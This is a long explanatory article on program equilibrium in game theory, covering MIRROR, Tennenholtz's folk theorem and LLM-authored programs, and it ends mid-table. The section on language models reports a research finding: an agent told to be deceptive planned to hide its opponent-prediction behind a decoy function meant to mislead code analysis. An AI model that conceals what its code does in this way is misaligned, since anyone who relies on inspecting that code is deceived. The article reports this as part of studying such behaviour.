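# Program equilibrium in game theory from McAfee and Howard to Tennenholtz and Fortnow

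## The prisoner's dilemma and the first self-recognising programs

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. It applies to games that people play by submitting computer programs. Each program receives the text of the other programs as input, and its output is its player's move. The game in which the programs move is called the base game, and the game of choosing programs is called the program game. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but the central example, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, is twenty years older. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard found it independently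 in the 1980s, and both used it on the prisoner's dilemma.

### The base game

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the usual story they are two arrested partners, and to defect is to inform on the other. The mathematician Albert Tucker often gets credit for the name, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry it first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs, with Row's number first:

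| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Howard lists three arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Defection is also the cautious choice, since it guarantees at least 1 while cooperation may bring 0. Finally, defection strictly dominates cooperation, because Row earns exactly one point more by playing D whatever Column does. A mixed strategy, in which a player chooses between moves at random with set probabilities, does not help, because Row's expected payoff falls by the probability of playing C. If both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would each get if both cooperated.

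A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. Here it is 1, because Column can play D, and Row's best response then earns 1. In some other games, the opponent has to randomise to hold a player to the minimax payoff. In matching pennies, one player wins a point if two coins show the same side and loses a point if they differ. That player can easily match any fixed choice by the opponent, but averages 0 if the opponent tosses a fair coin.

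An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff. Mutual cooperation meets this condition, but the outcome (0, 3) does not, because Row gets less than the minimax payoff of 1. A coin flip between (3, 0) and (0, 3) also meets it, because each player gets 1.5 on average.

Cooperation is easier to explain when the same two players keep meeting. Suppose that after each round there is a probability p of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Steady cooperation earns each player an expected total of 2/(1 − p). Defecting at once earns 3 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good whenever p is one half or more. The folk theorem for repeated games extends this threat to games in general. If the players give enough weight to later rounds, every feasible,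 individually rational payoff can occur in some equilibrium, because the others can hold a deviator to the minimax payoff. A payoff is feasible if some combination of moves, or some lottery over combinations, produces it. These threats work only if the players don't know which round is the last. If both know, they defect in it, which leaves nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the first. A single play has no later round in which to punish defection.

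### From identical reasoners to readable programs

There are still arguments for cooperating in a single play, and Howard began from one that Anatol Rapoport put forward in 1966. Suppose both players are fully rational and each knows that the other is. Row can then reason that Column faces the same problem, has the same powers of reasoning, and so will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so Row should cooperate. Rapoport did not argue for this forcefully. Douglas Hofstadter revived the argument in the 1980s as "superrationality", and held that it works as long as a player knows the other has similar mental abilities. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call Hofstadter's claim controversial, to say the least.

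The disagreement is over whether Row may treat Column's move as fixed. The dominance argument compares Row's two moves against the same move by Column. In Rapoport's argument, Column's move varies with Row's, although Row's decision does not cause Column's. Instead of settling this, Howard built a model with programs in place of people and no assumption that anybody is rational. To replace the assumption that the players know each other to be rational, Howard borrowed an idea from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a text as a single whole number, so that one program can take another as its input.

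Binmore drew the opposite conclusion from the same set-up. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) quotes the first part of his *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), which supposes that Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) exchange Gödel numbers before they play. Binmore wanted a rational player to cope with opponents who reason differently, and to have "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". On this view, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma remained irrational. The second part (1988) explores what it takes to model rational players as computing machines.

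Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, showed that a game without computers, in which the players see each other's strategies, cannot exist once each player has two or more moves. A strategy in that game would have to give a move against every strategy the opponent might hold. With two moves, there are four ways of responding to a list of two strategies, and sixteen ways of responding to a list of four. No list can include every way of responding to the strategies on it. For any list, the rule "against strategy s, play a move that s does not play against itself" differs from each strategy s on the list in its move against s, so the rule is missing from the list.

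Programs avoid the contradiction because each program is a finite text in a fixed language. The set of possible texts is settled before anyone plays, and players cannot use a response rule that no program can compute. Someone could try to implement Wärneryd's troublesome rule with a program that simulates its opponent's play against it and does the opposite, but that program would run forever against a copy of itself.

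### The regress of mutual simulation

The same thing happens to the most obvious program, which runs the opponent's text to see what the opponent will do and then picks a reply. This works against simple opponents. But when two such programs, A and B, play each other, A begins by running B on A's text. Inside that run, B begins by running A on B's text, and this inner A begins by running B again. Each run needs the result of the next, so neither program ever produces a move. Howard therefore added a rule that each program must answer within a fixed time or a fixed number of steps.

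Howard also noticed that in the prisoner's dilemma a program doesn't need to forecast its opponent's move to find the best reply, which is D either way. In games without a dominant move, a program that always finds the best reply can be impossible. Suppose a program for matching pennies halts against every opponent and always matches the opponent's coin. An opponent can submit a program that runs the first program against the opponent's own text and then shows the other side. The first program then fails to match, so no such program exists.

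Barasz and colleagues credit Luca Anderlini's *Some Notes on Church's Thesis and the Theory of Games* (1990) and David Canning with general results on the impossibility of optimal play for Turing machines that can read each other's code. Canning's *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992) also shows that two agents using computable algorithms that are common knowledge can act rationally within a natural class of solvable games, provided their opponents also use rational algorithms. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is possible on many other domains too, but each needs its own algorithm, and none is rational on all of them.

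### Howard's MIRROR

Howard's solution forecasts nothing. It compares two texts:

```
MIRROR
Input: the text of the opponent's program.
If that text is identical to the text of this program, play C.
Otherwise, play D.
```

The comparison always ends, so MIRROR always produces a move. It also never cooperates with a defector, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this second property unexploitable. Their name for MIRROR is CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs.

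The phrase "the text of this program" in the listing is difficult to implement. MIRROR receives the opponent's text as input but not its own, so it has to contain a description of itself. It cannot store a complete copy of itself, because the program would also include the instructions for using the copy and so would always be longer than the copy.

Howard's answer is to store about half of the program and use that half twice. Howard gives the idea first as an algorithm in ordinary English, which a slightly different wording turns directly into MIRROR:

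> Check whether the opponent's text consists of the passage quoted below followed by the same passage in quotation marks. If it does, play C. If not, play D. Here is the passage: "Check whether the opponent's text consists of the passage quoted below followed by the same passage in quotation marks. If it does, play C. If not, play D. Here is the passage:"

The program's text consists of a passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. The quoted half contains no description of itself, so the text doesn't grow without limit. The program compares the first half of another text with the quoted passage, and the second half with that passage in quotation marks. Any text that passes both checks matches the program's own text character for character.

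An appendix implements the idea in BASIC, a simple programming language of the period, in 37 numbered lines. Lines 10 to 180 hold the instructions. Lines 190 to 360 store the same eighteen instructions as text, each preceded by the word DATA, so line 10 is `linenum = 0` and line 190 is `DATA linenum = 0`. Line 370 is `END`. On its first pass through the stored text, the program puts a line number in front of each item and compares the result with the next line of the other program, which checks lines 10 to 180. On the second pass, it also inserts the word DATA after the line number to check lines 190 to 360. If any line differs, it prints "Different Program" and stops. If all the lines agree and the last one is `END`, it prints "Same Program". Replacing "Different Program" with the move D and "Same Program" with the move C, in both the instructions and the stored text, turns the program into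 MIRROR.

### The tournament

Howard placed the program in an imaginary tournament modelled on Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod, a political scientist, had published the results in 1980. His tournaments allowed a program to remember how a particular opponent had behaved. Howard's players are masked, so they cannot recognise individual opponents, but they can read their opponents' programs. Several copies of each program take part, and each player meets every other player once.

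Suppose five copies of MIRROR meet five copies of a program that always defects. Each defector plays nine games and earns 1 point in each, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR earns 2 points against each of the other four copies and 1 point against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

The size of the lead depends only on the number of copies. With m copies of MIRROR in a field of ten, a defector still gets 9 and a MIRROR gets 9 + (m − 1):

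| Copies of MIRROR | Always-defect programs | Points per MIRROR | Points per defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 18 | – |

A lone MIRROR does no worse than the defectors around it, and a second copy is enough to put both ahead.

Defection still dominates cooperation, since a player who could switch MIRROR's move from C to D and change nothing else would gain a point. But players submit programs, and any program that plays differently against MIRROR must have a different text, so the opposing MIRROR plays D against it. Against MIRROR, a player therefore gets 2 by submitting a copy and at most 1 by submitting anything else. MIRROR punishes defection within the single play, rather than in later rounds as in a repeated game. Howard's model thus also gives a definite meaning to Rapoport's idea that like players will choose alike, because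 here they run the same program and can check that they do.

Howard adds that in a population made up entirely of MIRROR no small group of invaders could exploit the residents, and that the invaders would die out after a few generations of competition. If N copies of MIRROR face k invaders that always cooperate with one another, an invader can earn at most 1 from each MIRROR and 2 from each fellow invader, or N + 2(k − 1) in all. A MIRROR earns at least 2(N − 1) + k. Each MIRROR therefore leads each invader by at least N − k, so the residents stay ahead as long as they are the majority. The same calculation applies to any other self-recognising program that arrived first.

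### McAfee's earlier version

Just before the paper went to print, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had already established the result independently and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. A note at the end of Howard's paper credits McAfee. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, also names McAfee and Howard as the first to show that mutual cooperation is possible when programs can read each other's source code, and mentions McAfee's discussion of programs that can reproduce their own text.

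According to LaVictoire and colleagues, the two solutions are the same program in different languages. Howard wrote it in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in recursion theory, the branch of logic that studies what is computable. The general tool for self-reference in that field is Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938. It guarantees that for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as an input, some program carries out the procedure on its own text. Howard built a program of this kind by hand, using stored DATA lines.

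LaVictoire and colleagues also point out that the two programs would defect against each other if someone fed them to an interpreter that could run both. They would defect because their texts differ, even though two authors had independently arrived at the same rule for cooperating.

### How wide the circle can be

Howard recognised this weakness. Adding extra spaces to one line of the BASIC listing and changing the corresponding DATA line to match produces a new program that recognises its own copies but rejects the original. Five players with the first version and five with the second would earn 13 points each, whereas ten players with the same version would earn 18 each. Howard remarks that hostility between groups with minute differences also occurs in the real world, and he calls it a genuine problem how to cooperate more widely without becoming open to exploitation.

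The two spellings also show that no program is best against all opponents, even in the prisoner's dilemma. A program can earn 2 against either spelling only if it is an exact copy of that spelling, and no program can be an exact copy of both.

Howard's remedy is to compare only part of the two programs. A more sophisticated program could look for the subroutine that its opponent uses to play the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperate if that subroutine is identical to its own. The rest of the two programs could then differ. They could even keep records of earlier games, as long as they ignored those records when playing this one. However, a hostile program might contain the cooperative subroutine but never run it, and no general method can tell from an arbitrary program's text which of its parts will run. The idea is safe if the tournament rules give the subroutine a fixed place and guarantee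 that it alone chooses the move. Later authors instead wrote programs that simulate their opponents in a controlled way or prove theorems about them.

Howard also used the subroutine to answer a philosophical objection. If both players run the same program, one might say that there is only one player, and so no prisoner's dilemma. Howard answers that programs that share a single subroutine and differ everywhere else are two individuals, just as twins are. Their cooperation also differs from the kind biologists find among relatives. Relatives share genes, and the payoff to a shared gene is the sum of the two players' payoffs: 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 if one side defects, and 2 if both do. Those totals leave no conflict to resolve, whereas Howard's programs face the original payoff table.

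Howard's second construction is a pair of programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although neither recognises itself. One way to build them is to store the same template in both and let them differ in a single letter. P checks whether its opponent is the template with Q's letter, and Q checks whether its opponent is the template with P's letter. Two copies of the same program defect against each other. In a field of five P and five Q, each program earns 2 from each of its five partners and 1 from each of the four other copies of itself, for a total of 14. Howard offers this as a model of symbiosis but cannot say whether anything in nature works this way.

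Biologists call a related possibility the green-beard effect, in which one gene produces both a visible label and a tendency to help others who bear it. A mutant that had the label but did not help others would ruin the arrangement. In Howard's model the label is the program itself, so a cheat cannot copy the label without copying the behaviour.

### A faster program that forecasts a slower one

Howard returns to simulation near the end of his paper, in a form that avoids the regress. He supposes that some programs run on a fast computer and others on a slow one, and that a fast program always has time to work out what a slow program will do against it. The fast program can then play the same move it predicts the slow one will play. Howard calls this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT, after TIT-FOR-TAT, the rule that did so well in Axelrod's tournaments by copying the opponent's previous move. Against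 TAT-FOR-TAT, a slow program gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it should cooperate. Howard compares the slow program's position to Newcomb's problem, in which a person must choose which boxes to take after a reliable predictor has filled them according to its forecast of that choice.

Programs benefit from being able to forecast their opponents' moves. For example, a population might contain two copies of a fast program that plays TAT-FOR-TAT and also recognises itself, and four copies each of two types of slow program. Each slow program stores a listing of the fast program and cooperates with it, cooperates with its own copies, and defects against everyone else. A fast program gets 2 in each of its nine games, for a total of 18 points. A slow one gets 4 from the two fast programs, 6 from its three copies and 4 from the four programs of the other slow type, for a total of 14.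 The problem of the extra spaces no longer arises for the fast program, because both slow types cooperate with it however they are written.

Howard drops the time limit and requires only that every program eventually stop. One kind of program simulates N steps of its opponent, copies the opponent's move if it has finished by then, and defects otherwise. Two such programs with the same N cannot forecast each other, because simulating N steps takes more than N steps, so both defect unless they also recognise copies of themselves. For any given opponent, a program with a large enough N can forecast its move, but another program with a still larger N can forecast that program, so no program can forecast all the others.

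Section 10.4 of Ariel Rubinstein's textbook *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) extended the idea of the self-recognising program to base games other than the prisoner's dilemma. It treats the choice of a program as a move in a larger game. Oesterheld credits Rubinstein and Tennenholtz with introducing program games and with a folk theorem for them.

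## Tennenholtz's program equilibrium and its folk theorem

McAfee and Howard had each built a program for one base game. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), defined the program game for any finite base game and proved a folk theorem for it. The practical motive was the Internet, where people had begun to let software such as eBay's bidding proxies act for them. In the paper's example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Both would rather have all of the space open than none of it, but each does best when only the other's is open, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

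### A language for readable programs

Tennenholtz starts from an observation in John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC computer. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that any program, including itself, can read and compare with other files. An instruction can therefore refer to the text of another player's program.

The base game has n players, each with a finite list of moves. Player i submits a program pᵢ that outputs a mixed strategy, written as a list of probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, (1,0) means certain cooperation and (0,1) certain defection. Independent random draws from these strategies then determine the players' moves, giving player i an expected payoff Uᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ). In a program equilibrium, no player i can raise Uᵢ by changing pᵢ alone.

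This definition depends on which programs players may submit, and an appendix specifies them with a formal grammar. A program can store a mixed strategy in a variable, test whether two items are equal, branch with IF, THEN and ELSE, and issue the command DO, which outputs a mixed strategy and ends the run. The names P1 to Pn stand for the submitted texts, MYPROGRAM for the program's own text, and MYINDEX for the number of the player who submitted it. Howard had to build a self-description out of DATA lines, but Tennenholtz's language provides one through MYPROGRAM. The language has no loops, so every program stops. For richer languages, Tennenholtz would require every program to reach a DO command whatever the other players submit.

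A program is malformed if it breaks the grammar or fails to determine a single valid output. A player who submits one gets a payoff worse than any in the base game, and the other players get payoffs better than any in it. Nobody can gain by submitting a malformed program, so the proofs can ignore such programs.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennenholtz's first theorem covers every prisoner's dilemma. Let each player get a if both cooperate and d if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets c and the cooperator b, with c > a > d > b. In Howard's version these payoffs are a = 2, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 1. Both players submit a self-recognising program, which takes three lines in this language:

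```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0);
ELSE DO(0,1);
STOP;
```

As with MIRROR, two copies cooperate and each earn a payoff of a. If one player submits any other text, the other player's program defects, and the deviator gets at most d. Since d is less than a, neither player gains by deviating.

### The folk theorem and its punishment program

The second theorem extends this to every finite game. Any individually rational combination of mixed strategies is the outcome of some program equilibrium, and the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible, individually rational ones. Write vᵢ for player i's minimax payoff when the other players randomise independently, and minimax(i,j) for player j's part in holding player i to it. Suppose the players want to play an agreed combination of strategies that gives each player i at least vᵢ. They all submit one program, which works as follows:

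1. For every two players i and j, store minimax(i,j) in the variable X(i,j). This is what player j will do if player i deviates.
2. For every player i, store i's agreed strategy in X(i,i).
3. Go through the other players in order. If player i's text differs from MYPROGRAM, play X(i, MYINDEX) and stop.
4. If every text matches, play X(MYINDEX, MYINDEX).

Everybody submits the same text, but the players can have different roles because MYINDEX differs from player to player. If nobody deviates, every test passes and the programs play the agreed strategies. If player i alone submits another text, every other program detects it and plays its part in punishing i, who gets at most vᵢ and would have got at least that much under the agreement. The punishment also works when it has to be random, as in matching pennies, because the draw happens after the programs have finished and no program can read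 its result.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the theorem allows. With Howard's payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. If Row cooperates with probability x and Column with probability y, Row expects 1 − x + 2y and Column expects 1 − y + 2x. Suppose they agree that Row will always cooperate and Column will cooperate three times out of four. Row then expects 1.5 and Column 2.25. The common program stores four strategies:

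| Variable | Strategy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| X(1,1) | (1, 0) | Row's side of the agreement |
| X(2,2) | (¾, ¼) | Column's side of the agreement |
| X(1,2) | (0, 1) | Column's punishment of Row |
| X(2,1) | (0, 1) | Row's punishment of Column |

If the players were choosing moves directly, Row could defect for an expected payoff of 2.5, and Column could defect for a payoff of 3. In the program game, either player can defect only by submitting a program with a different text. The other program then defects too, and the player who deviated gets at most 1.

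A three-player game shows why the program needs a separate punishment for each player. Each player points at one of the other two. If two players point at each other, they get 3 each and the third gets 0. Otherwise the pointing forms a circle and everyone gets 2. Suppose the players agree that player 1 will point at 2, 2 at 3, and 3 at 1. In the base game, player 2 would do better by pointing back at player 1. In the program game, players 1 and 3 respond to player 2's new text by pointing at each other, which leaves player 2 with 0.

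### Why no equilibrium pays less than the minimax payoff

Tennenholtz explicitly proves only that the agreed payoffs can occur in equilibrium. The theorem also requires the converse, that no program equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax payoff. This is immediate in an ordinary game, since a player can always switch to the best reply to what the others are doing, but in a program game switching changes the text of the player's program, and the other programs may react to that change.

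For two players, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that player i has a mixed strategy that earns at least vᵢ on average whatever the opponent does. By submitting a program that always outputs this strategy, player i gets at least vᵢ on average however the opponent's program reacts.

With three or more players, a player may be able to guarantee only less than the minimax payoff. Suppose players 1 and 2 each show heads or tails while player 3 chooses A or B. Player 3 gets 0 for choosing A when both coins show heads, 0 for choosing B when both show tails, and 1 otherwise. If players 1 and 2 randomise independently, they minimise player 3's expected payoff by tossing fair coins, which holds it to ¾. But in a language that let their programs work out player 3's probabilities from the text of player 3's program, they could both show heads whenever A was at least as likely as B, and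 both show tails otherwise. Player 3's expected payoff would then never exceed ½. If players 1 and 2 were indifferent between all outcomes, these programs and player 3's best response would form an equilibrium in which player 3 gets less than the minimax payoff.

The language in Tennenholtz's appendix rules this out. Its programs can test whether submitted texts are equal, but they cannot look inside a text or compare it with a stored one, so Howard's pair P and Q cannot be written in it. Suppose player i submits a text that nobody else has submitted. Whatever this text is, the pattern of equal and unequal texts is the same, so the other programs give the same outputs. Player i can therefore submit a program that plays the best reply to those outputs, adding an unused variable if necessary to make the text new. By the definition of vᵢ, that reply earns at least vᵢ. The converse thus holds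 for any number of players in this language, though not in every language. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, accordingly state the theorem as an "if and only if" for n players, subject to restrictions on the available programs.

### What the theorem added, and its limits

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. Tennenholtz's paper went beyond Howard's and McAfee's programs by adding a named, exactly defined solution concept and a construction that works for any finite game with any number of players. Rubinstein's textbook had already covered games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz also presents program equilibrium as a way to give a precise meaning to conditional promises such as "I will cooperate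 if you will cooperate".

As in Howard's model, defection remains dominant in the base game, and cooperation depends on binding each player to a program text that the other programs can read. Cooperation would fail if Row could override the program's output, or show one text and run another. Tennenholtz remarks that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out the moves. If they are separate, something other than the computer has to hold the players to their programs' outputs.

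The theorem covers only payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently, so it leaves out those that require them to link their moves, for example through a shared coin flip. Like MIRROR, the punishment program rejects a copy of itself that has one extra space.

It also deters only players who deviate alone. In the pointing game, players 1 and 2 could both submit new programs and point at each other, which would raise their payoffs from 2 to 3. Player 3's program would find player 1's new text first and punish player 1 by pointing at player 2, but this would change nothing. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, mention that Monderer and Tennenholtz later used a related model to study strong equilibria, which also withstand deviations by groups.

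### Which equilibrium the players reach

The prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many program equilibria. With Howard's payoffs, the players can sustain any probabilities of cooperation x and y for which neither is more than twice the other. The possible payoffs range from 1 for Row and 2.5 for Column to 2.5 for Row and 1 for Column, and include 2 each and 1 each. Each pair of probabilities requires its own program text. If the players submit programs for different pairs, the texts don't match and both programs defect.

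Mutual defection is also a program equilibrium. If Column's program always defects, Row can do no better than to defect too. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium of the program game, with programs that ignore their input. The folk theorem shows that the program game can have good equilibria that the base game lacks, but the bad ones remain, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a good one.

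Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria of this kind require a high degree of coordination. They compare the problem to a sale in a real estate office that stocks many contracts, perhaps infinitely many, where the sale takes effect only if buyer and seller sign the same one. That is hard to imagine if the two cannot communicate. If they can talk beforehand, even without binding themselves, Kalai and colleagues think it fairly likely that they will settle on one contract, as people do in real life. This is an informal observation, not a theorem, and it is most convincing when the players only need to choose the same text. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row and Column prefer different agreements, so they may also disagree about which one to choose, and talking may not be enough to settle it.

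Weak dominance gives a better argument against mutual defection in particular. One program weakly dominates another if it never earns less and sometimes earns more. In Tennenholtz's language, the self-recognising program weakly dominates a program that always defects. Against a copy of the self-recognising program, it earns 2 and the constant defector earns 1. Against any other program, the two earn the same, because both defect and the opponent's program cannot distinguish between them. A player who thinks there is any chance of meeting the self-recognising program should therefore prefer it to constant defection. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example in which each member of a divorcing couple can hire a lawyer who cooperates only with lawyers of the same type. Hiring that lawyer is weakly dominant among the few options the example allows.

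In a richer language the argument fails, because an opponent could write a program that defects against the self-recognising program and cooperates with everything else. Against that opponent, constant defection would earn 3 and the self-recognising program would earn 1. Even in Tennenholtz's language, the argument does not help players choose among the many cooperative texts.

Duclaux and colleagues studied selection within a fixed set of eight programs, including constant cooperation, constant defection, and DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Each player received 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 3 and the other player received −1. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which the rest can be built, in three separate groups.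 Players always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the third. The second group is a single equilibrium in which both players choose their programs at random, cooperate with each other with probability 11/18, and each expect a payoff of 1.5.

They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population they started at random ended in full cooperation. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% did. This is evidence that mutual defection can be an equilibrium and still be hard to reach, but the result depends on which programs the researchers included. For example, several different programs in their set of eight cooperate with one another, whereas a self-recognising program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

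### Language models as authors of programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. In their main experiment, two Kimi-K2 agents each wrote a Python program that could read the opponent's current source code. The programs played ten rounds of a base game, and the agents then saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs. Each match had ten such cycles, and the researchers ran each pairing ten times. One base game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defected, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and gain a point for every coin they collect, but the opponent loses two points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

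Each agent was instructed to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so with deception where it helped. Agents of every type generally scored best against cooperative partners, and the other two types exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first cycle. After that, the agents adapted mainly by rewriting their programs between cycles, and in the prisoner's dilemma the programs became simpler, settling on variants of TIT-FOR-TAT.

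Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate competition among the three types. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, the starting mixture determined whether the population became all cooperative or all deceptive, and both outcomes were stable. They call these results approximate program equilibria. The test is much weaker than Tennenholtz's definition because each type competed only with the other two, not with every possible program.

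In a further experiment on the problem of matching texts, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, not just identical ones. In each of ten runs, two agents wrote their programs without coordinating, and the programs played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated in 85.5% of all moves, and in 305 of the 306 that followed a round of mutual cooperation. However, the instructions also recommended cooperating at first and falling back on TIT-FOR-TAT when in doubt. Two programs that did only this would cooperate throughout without reading each other's code, so the result is weak evidence that comparing texts produced the cooperation.

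One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The finished program predicted the move but had no decoy. Such a decoy could mislead a program that analyzes its opponent's code, but it would not affect one that only checks whether the two programs' texts are identical.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with strategies written in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum of 60 equally or takes all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Nine strategies played both roles against one another and against themselves. Mirror, which shares only with recipients who would share with it, scored highest with 59.1 points. Constant sharing scored 48.1, and constant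 taking came last with 40.4.

When Mirror meets its own copy, its rule allows both players to share or both to take. The language model judge chose sharing, and Glass attributes that outcome to the judge rather than the strategy. Everyone taking is still a Nash equilibrium among the nine strategies, but constant taking is weakly dominated. Glass shows that a player who gives each of the nine some chance of appearing would never choose it.

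That still leaves more than one cooperative result. Glass simulated populations under strong selection for higher-scoring strategies, from 2,000 random starting points. In 79.6% of them, strategies that punish unconditional sharers took hold and these sharers died out. In the other 20.4%, strategies that protect unconditional sharers took hold and the sharers survived. Almost everyone shared in both cases, and the initial proportions of the two rival strategies largely determined which prevailed.

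## The commitment folk theorem of Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet

Computer programs, price advertisements, contracts and instructions to a lawyer can all make a player's move depend on what another player has committed to. Kalai and colleagues built a model that covers all of these. Their folk theorem includes the payoffs that players can reach only by correlating their moves, which Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out.

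### Promises that contradict each other

Suppose two shops each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible. In the prisoner's dilemma, if each player promises to match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the promises. If one player promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both promises.

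These promises are circular because each player's final move depends on the other's. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by letting a commitment depend only on the opponent's commitment. A newspaper could enforce this by requiring every advertisement to contain a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both shops post $500 and promise to sell for $50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at $450. If one posts $500 and the other $480, the first sells at $430 and the second at $450.

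Nigel Howard (not the J. V. Howard who wrote MIRROR) had proposed another solution in the book *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971). He arranged the promises in levels. At the lowest level, players choose moves in the base game, and at each higher level they choose rules for responding to the opponent's choice one level down. J. V. Howard mentions that Rapoport came to support this approach.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, Column has four rules for responding to Row's move: always cooperate, always defect, match it, or do the opposite. Row then has sixteen rules for responding to Column's choice of rule. Suppose Column matches, and Row cooperates if Column matches and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and get 2. If Column switches to another rule, Row defects and Column gets at most 1. If Row defects against the matching rule, Column defects too and Row gets 1. Neither gains by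 changing, so cooperation is an equilibrium of this larger game, which Nigel Howard called a metagame. In *Prisoner's Dilemma: The Solution by General Metagames* (1976), he offered the solution as a description of behaviour, not advice.

The levels prevent circularity, but there are infinitely many of them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this complexity may be why metagames found few applications. Their own model needs only one level.

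### Devices and voluntary commitment

Each player has a set of commitment devices, D₁ for player 1 and D₂ for player 2. A response function R assigns a pair of base-game moves to every pair of devices, so the outcome is always well defined. R can be any such function. D₁, D₂ and R together make up a device space. The players choose their devices simultaneously and may randomize.

A device space is voluntary if each player can play the base game without committing. For every move, the player must have a neutral device that makes that move whatever device the opponent chooses. The opponent's devices must also respond in the same way to all of the player's neutral devices, so their responses can depend on whether the player has committed, but not on which move an uncommitted player has picked.

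This option guarantees each player at least the minimax payoff in any equilibrium, because the opponent responds to an uncommitted player with a particular move or random mixture of moves, and the player can choose the best reply to it.

Kalai and colleagues' example of the divorcing couple fits this model. The spouses face a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who is always aggressive. The lawyers know each other's types. Each spouse can also appear in person and either cooperate or be aggressive. With J. V. Howard's payoffs, one spouse gets the following:

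| Own choice | Other hires flexible | Other hires tough | Other cooperates in person | Other is aggressive in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate in person** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Be aggressive in person** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 2, and a spouse who switches to anything else gets at most 1. The flexible lawyer resembles a self-recognising program, but recognises a type of lawyer instead of an exact text. The flexible lawyer does not cooperate with a spouse who cooperates in person, because the lawyer cannot distinguish that spouse from one who is about to be aggressive.

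### A coin flip that neither player controls

Cooperation between the lawyers requires only one pair of moves. In the fight-or-relinquish game, no single pair gives both players more than 2:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
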